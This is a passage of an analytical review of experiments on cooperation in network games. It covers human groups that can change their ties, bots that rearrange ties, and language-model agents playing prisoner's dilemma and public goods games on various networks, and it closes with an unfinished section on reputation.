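Players rarely cut ties, with cuts making up only 10 per cent of all changes, and cooperators accepted roughly 40 per cent of proposals from defectors. The payoffs explain much of this, since cutting off a defector saved a cooperator 1 point a round, while a new cooperating partner added 4. But in some conditions nearly everyone was tied to everyone else by the fourth round, so there were hardly any new partners to add. Even then, cooperators who met a few defectors later in the game responded by defecting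 against all their partners, and defection spread through the group.

Wang and colleagues then changed the payoffs so that a cooperator lost 5 points when paired with a defector, and two defectors lost 1 point each. This made cutting ties with a defector worth more than finding another cooperator. Cuts rose to 22 per cent of all changes to ties. In seven of the nine games where players could change ties, cooperation was above 90 per cent in nine of the 12 rounds.

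On a fixed network, lowering every payoff by the same amount would not change what a selfish player should do. But people who can leave a partner also compare each tie with having no tie, which earns nothing. So a firm that loses only a little when a supplier skips a test may well keep that supplier, who then has little reason to change.

### When ties change too fast

In the simulations of *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, faster switching made it easier for cooperators to win. Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013) found a limit to this benefit in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*. They recruited 1,529 people for 90 games with about 17 players each, and nobody could play twice. The payoffs and the rules for changing ties matched those of the 2011 experiment, but the researchers tested nine values, from 0 to 100 per cent,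 for the share of pairs that the computer picked each round.

Cooperation started at about 65 per cent on average. It stayed fairly steady over the 15 rounds at a rate of 70 per cent, but visibly declined at rates of 0, 30 and 100 per cent.

Slow change failed because people first collected as many partners as possible, including defectors, and became choosy only once they had plenty. At a rate of 10 per cent, the number of ties took nine rounds to level off. By then many cooperators had defecting neighbours, and people gave up cooperation more easily than they resumed it. In the curves Shirado and colleagues fitted, a cooperator had an even chance of defecting when 42 per cent of neighbours cooperated, but a defector had an even chance of cooperating only at 86 per cent. If half of everyone's neighbours cooperated, about 40 per cent of cooperators would defect in the next round, while 29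 per cent of defectors would cooperate.

Very fast change failed because defectors kept reconnecting with cooperators who had cut ties with them. The computer randomly chose which member of a pair could act, and the other could not object. If the cooperator always cuts the tie and the defector always restores it, they will be connected half of the time in the long run, regardless of how often the computer picks them. At a rate of 100 per cent, the chance that they are connected reaches one half after a single round.

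Shirado and colleagues found that cooperators cut ties with defectors faster than defectors formed new ones only when the rate of partner change was between 70 and 90 per cent. Some people defected throughout and seemed unaffected by losing partners. At the highest rates, defection spread from these people to conditional cooperators who couldn't get away from them.

The optimum probably depends on the rule that nobody can refuse a new tie. When Wang and colleagues required consent, more frequent changes brought diminishing gains but never did harm. Shirado and colleagues expected that requiring consent would have changed their results, and they emphasized the rise and fall more than the exact peak. In a market where either side can decline a deal, more freedom to switch partners may never be harmful.

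The two experiments with matching rules also had different results at the 30 per cent rate, which sustained cooperation in 2011 but not in 2013. The 2011 games may have been too short to reveal a slow decline in cooperation. With a 20 per cent chance of stopping after each round, they would last five rounds on average, and only about 13 per cent would reach a tenth round.

### Bots that rearrange ties

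People often fail to cut ties that harm them, but a prompt from someone else might help. Shirado and Christakis (2020) used simple bots to give such prompts in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*. Groups of 16 people played 30 rounds in which they could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give each neighbour 10 cents. Each round, the computer let 5 per cent of pairs reconsider their tie, under the same rules as before.

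In most conditions, each person also had a tie to one bot. After each round, the bot offered its person one extra chance to make or break a tie with another human player, and the person could decline. These bots always cooperated, and differed only in which ties they proposed to change. The average percentage of people cooperating, over eight groups per condition, was:

| What the bots offered | First round | Last round |
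|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1 | 36.4 |
| A change to a randomly chosen tie | 67.2 | 68.1 |
| A new tie to a cooperator | 69.9 | 31.7 |
| An end to a tie with a defector | 60.4 | 79.4 |

The extra offers tripled the rate at which ties could change, to 16 per cent. Cooperation held steady even when these offers were random, so the higher rate alone was enough to sustain it. Choosing which ties to cut worked better, raising cooperation by 19 points. Groups with this policy had fewer ties at first but caught up by the end, and they were the only groups in which cooperators came to earn more than defectors. By chance, they also started with the least cooperation, so part of the rise may be a return to a normal level.

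The bots introduced people to cooperators, even when those people were defectors. This was meant to help, since good partners might encourage a defector to cooperate, but it left cooperators with more defecting neighbours, and many of them stopped cooperating. A marketplace that tries to help struggling sellers by sending them its most reliable customers could have a similar effect.

Bots that did not alter the ties made little difference, whether they always cooperated or played tit-for-tat, which means repeating the person's previous choice. This is consistent with the theory of reciprocating bots. With these payoffs and numbers of ties, the formula of Fu and colleagues requires a bot share of about 39 per cent, but bots made up less than a fifth of each person's neighbours here.

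In a second experiment, with 128 people in eight groups, Shirado and Christakis placed one bot with five ties in each group. The bot cut its ties to defectors and formed ties with cooperators. If a cooperator it was tied to had a defecting neighbour, the bot suggested that the cooperator cut the tie to that neighbour. Otherwise it offered to introduce the cooperator to another cooperator. Cooperation was significantly higher than in groups without a bot. Introductions eventually made up more than half of the bot's actions, although they had been harmful when bots offered them to everyone from the start.

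The policy of cutting ties with defectors also worked when people knew which neighbours were bots and which suggestions came from them. In a more recent study, *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), people chose between human partners and bots run by a language model, after an exchange of messages. Across three experiments with 975 people, the bots behaved more generously than the humans. People did not favour the bots while their identity was hidden, because they credited the bots' good conduct to other humans. When labels revealed the bots, people avoided them at first and then learned to prefer them.

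*Modeling Human Behavior in a Strategic Network Game with Complex Group Dynamics* (2025) likewise tested eight experienced players and found that they could not pick out the bots. In this small test, they were right 56.7 per cent of the time, compared with 57.1 per cent expected from guessing.

Whether a player is labelled human or AI matters less when people cannot choose their partners. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), groups of three people played ten rounds of a public goods game with one bot, which they were told was either a human or an AI. People's cooperation depended on how the group behaved, and the label did not predict it. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) proposes a direct comparison of human, AI and mixed groups whose ties can change, but does not carry it out.

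### What exclusion depends on

Exclusion can only work if people know who defected, if defectors can't shed that record, and if better partners are available. The main experiments provided all of this by design:

| Experiment | People per group | What players saw of a possible partner | Consent to a new tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rand and colleagues, 2011 | about 20 | Last choice | One side |
| Wang and colleagues | 24 | Up to five past choices | Both sides |
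| Shirado and colleagues | about 17 | Last choice | One side |
| Shirado and Christakis | 16 | Last choice | One side |

The software reported every choice correctly and free of charge, so nobody could hide a defection or be harmed by a false report. Outside the laboratory, checking on a partner takes effort, and *Know Thy Neighbor* found that cooperation can decline when people can change partners but have to pay for information about them.

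How much people need to know about each other is less clear. *Reputation drives cooperative behaviour and network formation in human groups* treats reputation as the main cause of cooperation. *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* reports a much larger experiment, with 2,675 people, that varied both what people knew about others and whether ties could change. Reputation influenced whom people chose as partners, but the level of cooperation depended only on whether people could change partners.

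These players could decide separately for each partner whether to cooperate, which may explain the result. They could punish a defector without harming anyone else, and they needed only their own experience to do so.

Information about other people's games seems to do little to increase cooperation when players cannot act on it. In *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*, Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016) had 156 people play repeated two-person games in groups of six. Telling them the outcomes of all games in the group, instead of only their own, did not make them more cooperative.

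How people can leave their partners also matters. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015), people could move around a partly empty grid, but this had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but broke up within a few rounds because those at the edges stopped tolerating defectors. Someone who moves on a grid leaves cooperating neighbours as well as defecting ones, and cannot stop a defector from moving in next door.

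In *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017) sorted people beforehand into egoists and those who care about others' payoffs, then placed them in separate or mixed networks. They found that concern for others fostered cooperation and changed how ties developed, so fear of losing partners may not fully explain why people cooperate. This is a reason to be cautious about expecting cooperation from agents that care only about their own profit, even where they can choose their partners freely.

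Excluded defectors could also form ties with each other. In the games of Wang and colleagues, defectors were more than twice as likely to propose ties to other defectors as to cooperators, but they ended up tied to each other about as often as expected by chance. With the original payoffs, two tied defectors still earned a point each, so a group of defectors could have sustained itself. With the modified payoffs, they lost money together, and near the end of the game they cut their ties to each other too.

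None of these experiments let a defector return to the same game under a new name. In the calculation for the fast condition, a player lost 259 points by defecting, mostly because strangers stayed away. If a new name hid the defection from strangers and only existing partners could recognize the player, the loss would drop to about 55 points, far less than the 200 gained. Owners can probably give an AI agent a new account much more easily than a person can build a new identity. Other agents could protect themselves by refusing to deal with newcomers, but that would also shut out honest ones.

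## Games between language-model agents on fixed networks

In each round of these games, a language model receives a text with the rules, some record of earlier play and a request for a choice. It has no built-in update rule, so its training and the prompt determine whether it copies successful neighbours, answers defection with defection or ignores its neighbours. Several teams have tested such agents on the kinds of network that earlier researchers used with simulated agents and people. The network usually affected cooperation, but the choice of model mostly had a larger effect.

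### The ring experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to repeat the ring experiment in which people had sustained cooperation when b/c was greater than k. The results therefore describe an early generation of agents. One version had eight agents with two neighbours each and b/c = 6. The other had 25 agents, lasted 15 rounds and covered the same nine combinations of k and b/c as the online experiment with people. The researchers ran each version five times.

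The prompt closely followed the instructions given to the human players. It told the model to pretend to be a human in a laboratory and to earn as many points as it could, with a dollar promised for every 300 points. After each round, an agent saw what each neighbour had chosen and earned, which gave it enough information to copy the most successful one.

GPT-3.5 cooperated about half of the time in all nine combinations. It often alternated between cooperating and defecting, which Han and colleagues attribute to the agents themselves and not to their neighbours. This could explain the similar rates, because an agent that alternates whatever happens around it will cooperate half of the time on any network and with any payoffs.

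GPT-4 responded more to its situation. In the small version, it cooperated more in the well-mixed population, where neighbours were reshuffled, than on a fixed ring, whereas people had done the opposite. Players in the well-mixed population had no memory of past encounters, so GPT-4 may have kept to its initial tendency to cooperate because it had no earlier defection to respond to.

On the larger rings, GPT-4 cooperated a lot when it had two neighbours and much less when it had more. Han and colleagues remark that it tended to establish cooperation whenever b/c was at least k, which resembles the theoretical condition. Network reciprocity is an unlikely cause, though, because defectors earned more than cooperators in these runs even when b/c was greater than k. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 was more willing to cooperate when the benefit was large and less willing when it had to give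 up payoff for many neighbours, which would produce a similar pattern without any clusters of cooperators.

The researchers also gave single agents four cooperating neighbours, then replaced those neighbours with defectors in stages. GPT-4 often cooperated at first and defected more as the number of defecting neighbours grew, while GPT-3.5 chose roughly at random throughout. GPT-4 behaved like a conditional cooperator, so defection could spread among such agents as it does among people.

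### Nine models on the networks from Aragón

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used newer models and much larger networks. They had LLM agents repeat the experiment that had been run with school students in Aragón, using the same two networks, the same payoffs and the exact sequence of tie changes from the reshuffled condition.

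The agents chose between options labelled "green" and "brown", because a model that recognised the prisoner's dilemma might have repeated what it had read about the game. The prompt told each agent to maximise its own earnings and described its neighbours as humans, which substantially affected how the models behaved. From the second round on, the prompt listed only the choices and payoffs from the previous round, so agents could not respond to earlier defections.

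The researchers first ran nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the lattice of 625 agents. Cooperation differed markedly between the models, even though the incentives and the network were the same. The 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 cooperated most. Two of the nine were Llama models that other developers had altered to weaken their safety training, and their levels of cooperation differed systematically from those of the original models.

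Meta's Llama 4 came closest to the students' average, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used it for the remaining runs. Its fit on the lattice is therefore weak evidence, since the best of nine candidates will often be fairly close. They then ran it on the heterogeneous network and with reshuffled ties. The mean share of cooperative choices was:

| | Fixed ties | Reshuffled ties |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, 625 agents | 0.291 | 0.238 |
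| Heterogeneous network, 604 agents | 0.314 | 0.361 |

With fixed ties, cooperation differed by only 0.023 between the two networks. It fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, as it had among the students. Fixing the ties raised cooperation by 0.053 on the lattice but lowered it by 0.047 on the heterogeneous network. Network reciprocity should have raised it on both, so hubs and stable neighbourhoods did not consistently protect these agents against defection.

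The largest gap in the table, 0.123, is between the two networks with reshuffled ties, where no cluster can last. Reshuffling left each agent's number of ties unchanged, so the number of ties is the obvious candidate cause. It can affect cooperation even if agents don't imitate each other. Suppose 24 per cent of all agents cooperate, and an agent cooperates if at least half of its neighbours did so in the last round. An agent with four random neighbours will then cooperate about 24 per cent of the time, but one with two will cooperate 42 per cent of the time, because it needs only one cooperating neighbour. Llama 4 did not follow such a simple rule, but any rule that is nonlinear in the share of cooperating neighbours can have this effect.

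The agents also differed from one another much less than the students did. On the fixed lattice, individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 0.170 among the students and 0.069 among the agents. If every agent had cooperated independently with a 29.1 per cent chance in each of the 51 rounds, the standard deviation would have been 0.064. The 625 copies of Llama 4 therefore had practically the same tendency to cooperate.

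On the heterogeneous network, the standard deviation of agents' cooperation rates was 0.148, more than twice what would be expected if every agent had cooperated at random with the same probability. All agents used the same model and the same kind of instructions, so most of the additional variation presumably came from their positions in the network. The network seems to have affected which agents cooperated but to have had little effect on how many did.

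The agents also reacted to their neighbours differently from the students. On the fixed lattice, after an agent had cooperated, its chance of cooperating again differed by 0.39 on average from that of a student in the same situation. After an agent had defected, it reacted to cooperating neighbours in the opposite direction to the students. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random, the gap after cooperation shrank to about 0.25. These gaps matter because the spread of defection depends on how each agent responds to a defecting neighbour, and two populations with the same average cooperation rate can respond very differently to one new defector.

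### Assigned personalities and hubs

Owners can make copies of one model behave differently by giving them different instructions. *NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) did this with instructions based on the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. Its 50 agents ran on the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, a very small model. They played 20 rounds and could treat each neighbour differently. Two cooperators earned 3 points each, and two defectors earned 1 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator earned nothing.

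An agent's prompt described its personality, the payoffs and its history with the neighbour in question. It also named that neighbour's personality type and gave the share of the agent's neighbours that had cooperated in the last round. The table shows the share of ties on which both agents cooperated, averaged over three runs with different random networks and personalities, along with the clustering Qiu reports for each type of network.

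| Network | Mutual cooperation (%) | Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, four ties each | 54.8 | 0.09 |
| Small-world, few ties moved | 53.1 | 0.34 |
| Small-world, many ties moved | 47.5 | 0.14 |
| Scale-free | 47.3 | 0.26 |

The first three networks ranked in this order in every run, and again with 100 and 300 agents. But the gap between any two networks in the table is modest, and smaller than the variation between runs on the regular network alone, where mutual cooperation ranged from 47.8 to 64.6 per cent.

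Qiu argues that closely connected neighbourhoods protect cooperators on the regular network, and that shortcuts let defectors get around this protection. But the regular network had the least clustering, which contradicts this argument. Its paths were also shorter than those of the first small-world network, averaging 3.0 steps compared with 3.6. The regular network seems to have been a random network in which every agent had four ties, not a lattice.

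The order of the table does match how unequally ties are distributed. Every agent on the regular network has the same number of ties. Moving ties at random gives some agents more than others, and the scale-free network is the most unequal of the four. Unequal numbers of ties may therefore have reduced cooperation among these agents, but this is a guess from four networks, and it doesn't hold for Google's Gemma 3, which cooperated most on the scale-free network when Qiu repeated the test.

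The effect of hubs was much larger. On the scale-free network, Qiu gave the five best-connected agents the same personality and assigned the other 45 at random. When the hubs were ENTJs, whose prompt described a confident natural leader who pursues success and dislikes weakness, both agents cooperated on 28.0 per cent of ties. The figure was 43.8 per cent for hubs with random personalities and 67.5 per cent for ESFJ hubs, who are sensitive to others' needs. The order was the same in two further runs and in larger networks, although the range narrowed to 38.8 to 61.5 per cent with 300 agents.

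Much of the difference between 28.0 and 67.5 per cent could come from the hubs' own choices, even if no other agent treated its non-hub neighbours any differently. The difference amounts to 38 of the 96 ties, and by the usual formula for how such networks grow, the five hubs would have had about 40 ties. Measuring the hubs' influence on other agents would require looking at the ties between agents that are not hubs.

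Some evidence suggests that behaviour did spread. When Qiu removed the line about the neighbours' last choices from the prompt, cooperation fell from about 45 to about 25 per cent. Removing the history with the particular neighbour made almost no difference. The agents apparently responded more to what was common among their neighbours than to what their current partner had done. If so, a defecting hub would make each of its many partners less cooperative towards everybody.

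This game let agents defect against a bad hub and keep cooperating with the rest, so an agent that used its records properly could contain the damage. The small Llama model mostly didn't do this, but a more capable model might well.

The personalities limit the result even more. In isolated pairs, "thinking" types such as ENTJ cooperated in 21.7 per cent of rounds, and "feeling" types such as ESFJ in 76.4 per cent. The ESFJ description included the words "Value harmony and cooperation", which is close to an instruction to cooperate. The experiment is therefore best read as a test of what happens when an operator tells its best-connected agents to be more or less cooperative, which is a realistic choice for a firm that writes an orchestrator's prompt. We learn little from it about how hubs behave without such instructions.

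### When experimenters make strategies spread by copying

None of the agents in the experiments described so far had to copy another agent, so the experiments did not meet the main condition of the classical theory. Two studies from 2026 come closer because the experimenters built copying into the system.

In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o played the repeated prisoner's dilemma on several kinds of network. Each agent's strategy was a prompt in English, French or Hindi. Over 100 generations, the strategies spread by replication and changed by mutation. Replication resembles what A's owner does in the trading example, and mutation adds small edits.

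Cooperation persisted in all three languages and on all the networks. It was highest on scale-free networks, in line with the classical simulations of hubs, and varied between extremes on complete networks and stars. More cooperative strategies tended to be fitter on most networks, but not on complete networks and stars, the two shapes for which the exact formula never favours cooperation.

This agreement is encouraging for the theory, but the games were repeated, so a strategy could reward cooperation and punish defection, which may explain why cooperation survived even on the complete network. The language of the prompts also affected the results, though the mathematical models have no equivalent variable. Populations prompted in Hindi drifted towards defection, and those prompted in French fluctuated the most. An earlier study, *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025),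 also had language-model agents adopt each other's strategies by pairwise imitation, in games with punishment, and reproduced the dynamics of mathematical models.

De Curtò and de Zarzà, in *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination*, went further and wrote the update rule themselves. Each of their 40 agents had an inclination to cooperate, a number between 0 and 1. In every step, Meta's Llama 3.3 recommended an action, and the agent's choice depended on both the recommendation and its inclination. The inclination then moved part of the way towards a target with three components:

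| Component | Weight | Effect on the inclination |
|---|---|---|
| Social learning | 40% | Moves towards the neighbours' average, more strongly if they earned more |
| Reinforcement | 35% | Rises with the agent's own payoff per tie |
| Advice | 25% | Moves towards the model's recommendation |

The payoffs were the same as Qiu's. After 30 of the 50 steps, the researchers turned six agents into defectors by setting their inclination to zero. Cooperation in the last ten steps averaged 59.5 per cent on a small-world network, 54.8 per cent on a random one and 46.0 per cent on a scale-free one. Each figure comes from a single run. Results varied enough across ten runs on small-world networks that the gap between the small-world and random figures could easily be chance.

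Before the researchers switched six of the 40 agents to defection, about 68 per cent of agents on the small-world network were cooperating. The switch alone would have reduced this to about 58 per cent, but cooperation dropped to 45 per cent within four steps before it recovered. On the scale-free network, it fell as low as 35 per cent. Defection appears to have spread beyond the six agents, as one would expect when agents move towards better-earning neighbours.

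De Curtò and de Zarzà also ran a version without social learning or reinforcement, in which only the model's advice changed an agent's inclination. Cooperation fell from 55 to 50 per cent and recovered to 52.5 per cent two steps later. A single confident recommendation moved an agent most of the way to the recommended behaviour, so the six defectors could return to cooperation before their neighbours had much reason to react. The result is therefore weak evidence that defection spreads only where agents copy. A fairer test would have kept the six defecting in both versions.

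The reinforcement component also makes comparison with theory difficult, because it depends on an agent's earnings, not its actions. A defector surrounded by cooperators earns 5 per tie, and the formula then sets the target for its inclination to cooperate at 0.92. A cooperator in the same place earns 3 per tie, and its target is 0.69. Successful defection therefore pushes an agent towards cooperation, whereas an owner interested in profit would conclude from the same figures that the agent should defect.

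With imitation alone, cooperation fell to 11.3 per cent. This agrees with the classical theory, because the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was below the agents' average of six ties. It was about 2.3 by the measure that Rand and colleagues used for games of this kind. The higher levels of cooperation in the full system must come from the other two components, one of which rewards exploiters for becoming cooperative.

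### The effect of the model and the effect of the network

Three studies varied both the model and the network, so their effects can be compared. These are Qiu's, de Curtò and de Zarzà's, and *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026). In the last of these, eight agents played 16 rounds of a public goods game in which cooperating cost 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents. The agents could change their ties during the game, so the researchers controlled only the starting networks.

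The table shows the difference between the highest and lowest cooperation rates, in percentage points. The first column of figures compares models on the same network, and the second compares networks with the same model. Where a study allows several comparisons, the table gives the smallest and largest differences.

| | Between models | Between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu, three models, four networks | 32 to 42 | 1 to 11 |
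| De Curtò and de Zarzà, four models, three networks | 27 | 14 |
| Fardnia and colleagues, four models, three networks | 57 to 81 | 0 to 57 |

In all three studies, changing the model could have a larger effect than changing the network. This was true in de Curtò and de Zarzà's system even though the model's advice had a weight of only a quarter in the update. The exact effect sizes are not very reliable, because they come from small populations and few runs, and the models in Qiu's comparison were all tiny.

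The wide range in the bottom right of the table comes from a single model, Gemma 3. When Fardnia and colleagues had all agents use the same model, Gemma 3 cooperated 19 per cent of the time when it started on a small-world network, 47 per cent on a scale-free one and 76 per cent on a random one. Mistral cooperated every time on every network. In Qiu's study, a small Qwen model cooperated between 5 and 6.3 per cent of the time on all four networks. Networks seem to matter most for models that have no strong tendency to cooperate or defect and that react to their surroundings.

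The higher cooperation on the random network is at least as likely to come from its smaller number of ties as from its random structure, which Fardnia and colleagues credit. In their runs with mixed models, agents started with an average of 6.25 ties on the small-world network, 3.5 on the scale-free network and 2.5 on the random one, and Gemma 3 cooperated more when it had fewer ties. GPT-4 showed the same tendency on the rings. Each additional tie increases what an agent gives up by cooperating in a round, and a model may respond directly to that loss. Fewer ties could therefore support cooperation among language-model agents through this direct response, whereas in the theory they support it through copying.

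Instructions can matter as much as the model. With a neutral prompt, agents in the same study cooperated 65 per cent of the time. Telling them to maximise the wealth of the whole society raised this to 93 per cent. Telling them to maximise their own wealth raised it almost as much, to 89 per cent, even though defecting always saves money in the current round. The agents may have been thinking ahead, or may have taken "wealth" as a cue to look for mutual gain.

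Because the model matters so much, results from one generation of models are a poor guide to the next. The most capable models in these experiments were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the largest version of Qwen3, and companies now deploy agents based on considerably stronger models. Stronger models are not necessarily more cooperative. In de Curtò and de Zarzà's system, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the largest Qwen3 ended at 33.8 per cent cooperation, compared with 60.3 per cent for the smaller Llama 3.3. Yet a smaller Qwen3 was the most cooperative of the nine models that Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested, so even models from the same family are not consistently cooperative or uncooperative.

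The prompts limit the results in a similar way. Han and colleagues asked their agents to pretend to be human, and Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues told theirs that their neighbours were human. A purchasing agent, by contrast, is told that it works for a firm and may be told that its counterpart is another program. A better test of whether defection would spread through a planned system would run the actual model with its actual instructions on the intended network, and include an agent that keeps defecting. That agent is needed because average cooperation in an undisturbed population does not show how the neighbours of a persistent defector would react.

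## Experiments on what agents see and whom they keep as partners

To isolate the effect of what agents see, Ilami and Heydari changed only the information network. Other researchers let agents drop partners, gossip about defectors or sign contracts. In all these experiments, agents could react to what they saw, but no rule made them copy whoever earned most.

### Ten agents watching one another

All ten agents ran on the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a small open-weight model, and had the same instructions. In each run, they played one of six games for 20 rounds. By default, an agent saw only its own record and a short summary of the group's last result. After the first round, Ilami and Heydari added one-way links, each showing one agent another agent's past choices but never its earnings. They did 1,080 runs, 12 for each setting.

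In the public goods game, each agent received 20 tokens a round and could put any number of them into a common pool. The pool grew fivefold, and all ten agents shared it equally. Each token contributed returned half a token to every agent, so the giver lost half a token and the other nine gained 4.5 between them. An agent defected by keeping its tokens and still taking a share of the pool.

With random links, the group's total earnings were as follows (later rounds count slightly less than earlier ones):

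| Links, out of 90 possible | Group earnings | Average contribution this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,299 | 13.1 |
| 25 | 8,735 | 12.0 |
| 70 | 6,204 | 7.1 |
| 90 | 5,514 | 5.7 |

Agents gave less than half as much when they could see everyone as when they could see nobody. The last column follows from the rules, under which the group would earn 2,566 if nobody ever gave anything and 12,830 if everyone always gave everything.

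Every agent could already see the size of the pool in the summary, so even without links it could work out what the others gave on average. The links added only who had given what. Seeing individual contributions apparently reduced cooperation, although a model this small may not have calculated the average itself.

Ilami and Heydari call a game misaligned if what attracts each agent harms the group. More links between agents lowered earnings in all three of their misaligned games. One was a threshold game, in which contributions earned nothing until they reached a total of 800 tokens. Another was a bar game, in which going to the bar paid off only if fewer than seven agents went. In the three aligned games, where following the others mostly helps, more links raised earnings in two and made no clear difference in the other.

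The decline was not always steady. In the threshold game, earnings fell from 3,628 with no links to 3,057 with 40, rose to 3,572 with 70, and fell to 2,793 with all 90. Ilami and Heydari suggest that links spread free-riding but also help agents cross the threshold together.

### Copying without regard to success

To explain these results, Ilami and Heydari use a standard equation for imitation. For a single agent i, it is

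a_i(next) = η·θ + (1 − η − κ)·a_i + κ·Σ_j m_ij·a_j.

Here a_i is the agent's last action, such as its contribution. The first term pulls the agent towards a target θ based on the feedback, with strength η. The second represents habit. The third pulls the agent towards the average action of the agents it can see, with strength κ. The weight of agent j in that average is m_ij (a quarter if i sees four agents). If an agent gave 12 tokens, the agents it sees gave 4 on average, the target is 20, η is 0.1 and κ is 0.3, it will next give 2 + 7.2 + 1.2 = 10.4 tokens.

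This equation leaves out earnings, so an agent follows a poor neighbour as readily as a rich one. The records of play support that part of the account. In the public goods game, an agent gave 0.38 tokens more for every extra token that the agents it could see had given on average in the previous round, after controlling for its own last contribution. The contributions of agents it couldn't see made almost no difference. If one of four visible agents stopped giving its usual 12 tokens, an agent would therefore give about 1.1 tokens less in the next round. This conditional cooperation lets defection spread along the information network even if defectors earn no more than their neighbours.

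How fast behaviour evens out across a network depends on its spectral gap. If agents did nothing except adopt the average of what they see, the differences between them would fade, and the spectral gap is the share that the slowest-fading difference would lose in each round. It equals one minus the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights m_ij. That difference would halve in little more than one round with a gap of 0.44, but would take about ten rounds, half the length of these games, with a gap of 0.07.

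Ilami and Heydari compared four networks with 40 one-way links each, arranged as 20 mutual ties. Group earnings in the misaligned games were:

| Network | Spectral gap | Public goods | Threshold | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 0.34 | 8,870 | 3,567 | 163 |
| Regular, same number of ties for all | 0.44 | 8,761 | 3,135 | 124 |
| Well-mixed | 0.40 | 8,032 | 3,425 | 151 |
| Two groups joined by a bridge | 0.07 | 6,189 | 3,110 | 110 |

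Agents in the two groups joined by a bridge earned the least in all three games, 13 to 33 per cent less than agents in the network with hubs, who earned the most. In the public goods game, this gap corresponds to average contributions of about 7 tokens in the bridged groups and 12 in the network with hubs. In the aligned games, the choice of network hardly mattered.

### Does a closed group entrench defection?

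Ilami and Heydari present this as a reversal of network reciprocity. Network reciprocity relies on agents copying successful agents, which the Qwen agents did not do. A closed group of them therefore reinforces whatever most members do, while on a well-connected network the influence of the whole population weakens local bad habits.

The classical theory, however, would not have predicted any protection here, so this isn't really a reversal. All ten agents shared one pool, so an agent that gave less always earned more than one that gave more, wherever the two were in the information network. On all four networks, agents that copied the best earner would have learned to free-ride. Network reciprocity requires cooperators to receive more help than defectors, and a common pool rules that out. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about closed groups whose members also trade mainly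 with one another.

The imitation equation doesn't produce the result either. If a group's members give 15, 15, 15, 5 and 5 tokens and all move to the average, they each give 11 and the total is still 55. Imitation also leaves the total unchanged on any network where all agents have the same number of mutual ties. This is true of the regular network and very nearly true of the two groups, so the equation predicts that both would raise about the same amount. Contributions can fall as they did only if something else lowers them, for instance if agents follow a low example more readily than a high one. Such a bias could well do more harm in a small group that keeps seeing the same free-rider, but the analysis did not test for it.

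Slow mixing only partly explains the ranking. The regular network mixes fastest but never ranked first. In the threshold game, its agents earned almost the same as those in the two groups, although its spectral gap is six times as large. Random networks with 40 links did slightly worse than either. In the threshold and bar games, the two networks with the most unequal numbers of ties ranked highest. Perhaps agents coordinate better when many of them watch the same few agents, but four networks are too few to settle this.

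The design also leaves open whether the bridge can keep free-riding from spreading between groups. All the agents were identical, so free-riding could start in both groups at once without crossing the bridge. If the researchers had planted one persistent defector in one group, the bottleneck at the bridge might have protected the other group.

The remaining evidence is a large difference in one public goods game, between networks that differ in several ways at once. The two groups have the highest clustering and modularity and the smallest spectral gap, so Ilami and Heydari don't attribute the difference to any single property. They also acknowledge that they used only one model. Ten copies of a 7B model are very different from a market of purchasing agents, and a stronger model might treat a free-rider as a warning instead of an example. The good result for hubs needs particular caution,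 because in Qiu's experiment cooperation rose or fell substantially depending on the personality given to the hubs.

The finding about the amount of information is firmer because it is based on seven levels of visibility and a direct measurement of how agents responded. An operator that wants agents to keep contributing to something shared shouldn't assume showing them everyone's record will help.

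### Agents that can change their ties

Agents in the public goods game could respond to a free-rider only by giving less to everybody. Among people, being able to leave a defector often sustained cooperation, and Fardnia and colleagues gave agents a similar choice. After each round, a program randomly picked one of an agent's neighbours or non-neighbours. The agent then decided, based on that player's last action, whether to keep or drop an existing tie or add a new one.

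When two agents ran on each of four models, the results were:

| Starting network | Ties at the start, out of 28 | Average ties per agent, start to end | Cooperation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | 25 | 6.25 to 6.5 | 66 |
| Scale-free | 14 | 3.5 to 5.75 | 70 |
| Random | 10 | 2.5 to 5 | 76 |

Density may explain this ranking better than the random structure does, because the "small-world" network had all but three of the possible ties.

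Cooperation cost more on denser networks because agents paid 5 cents per neighbour to cooperate. This came to about 31 cents a round on the small-world network and 12.5 cents on the random one. Each agent started with a dollar, so one surrounded by defectors could afford three rounds of cooperation on the small-world network and eight on the random one before the rules forced it to defect. Some of the recorded defection may therefore have come from agents running out of money. Llama 3 went against the pattern of less cooperation on denser networks. It cooperated 97 per cent of the time on the two denser networks and 87 per cent on the random one.

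The experiment also had no version with fixed ties, so it can't show whether choosing partners helped. Agents in the mixed groups mostly added ties. In groups running on a single model, the cooperative models gained ties and Gemma 3 lost them, as one would expect if agents avoid defectors, but this isn't evidence that avoidance made any agent more cooperative.

### Reputation and the cutting of ties

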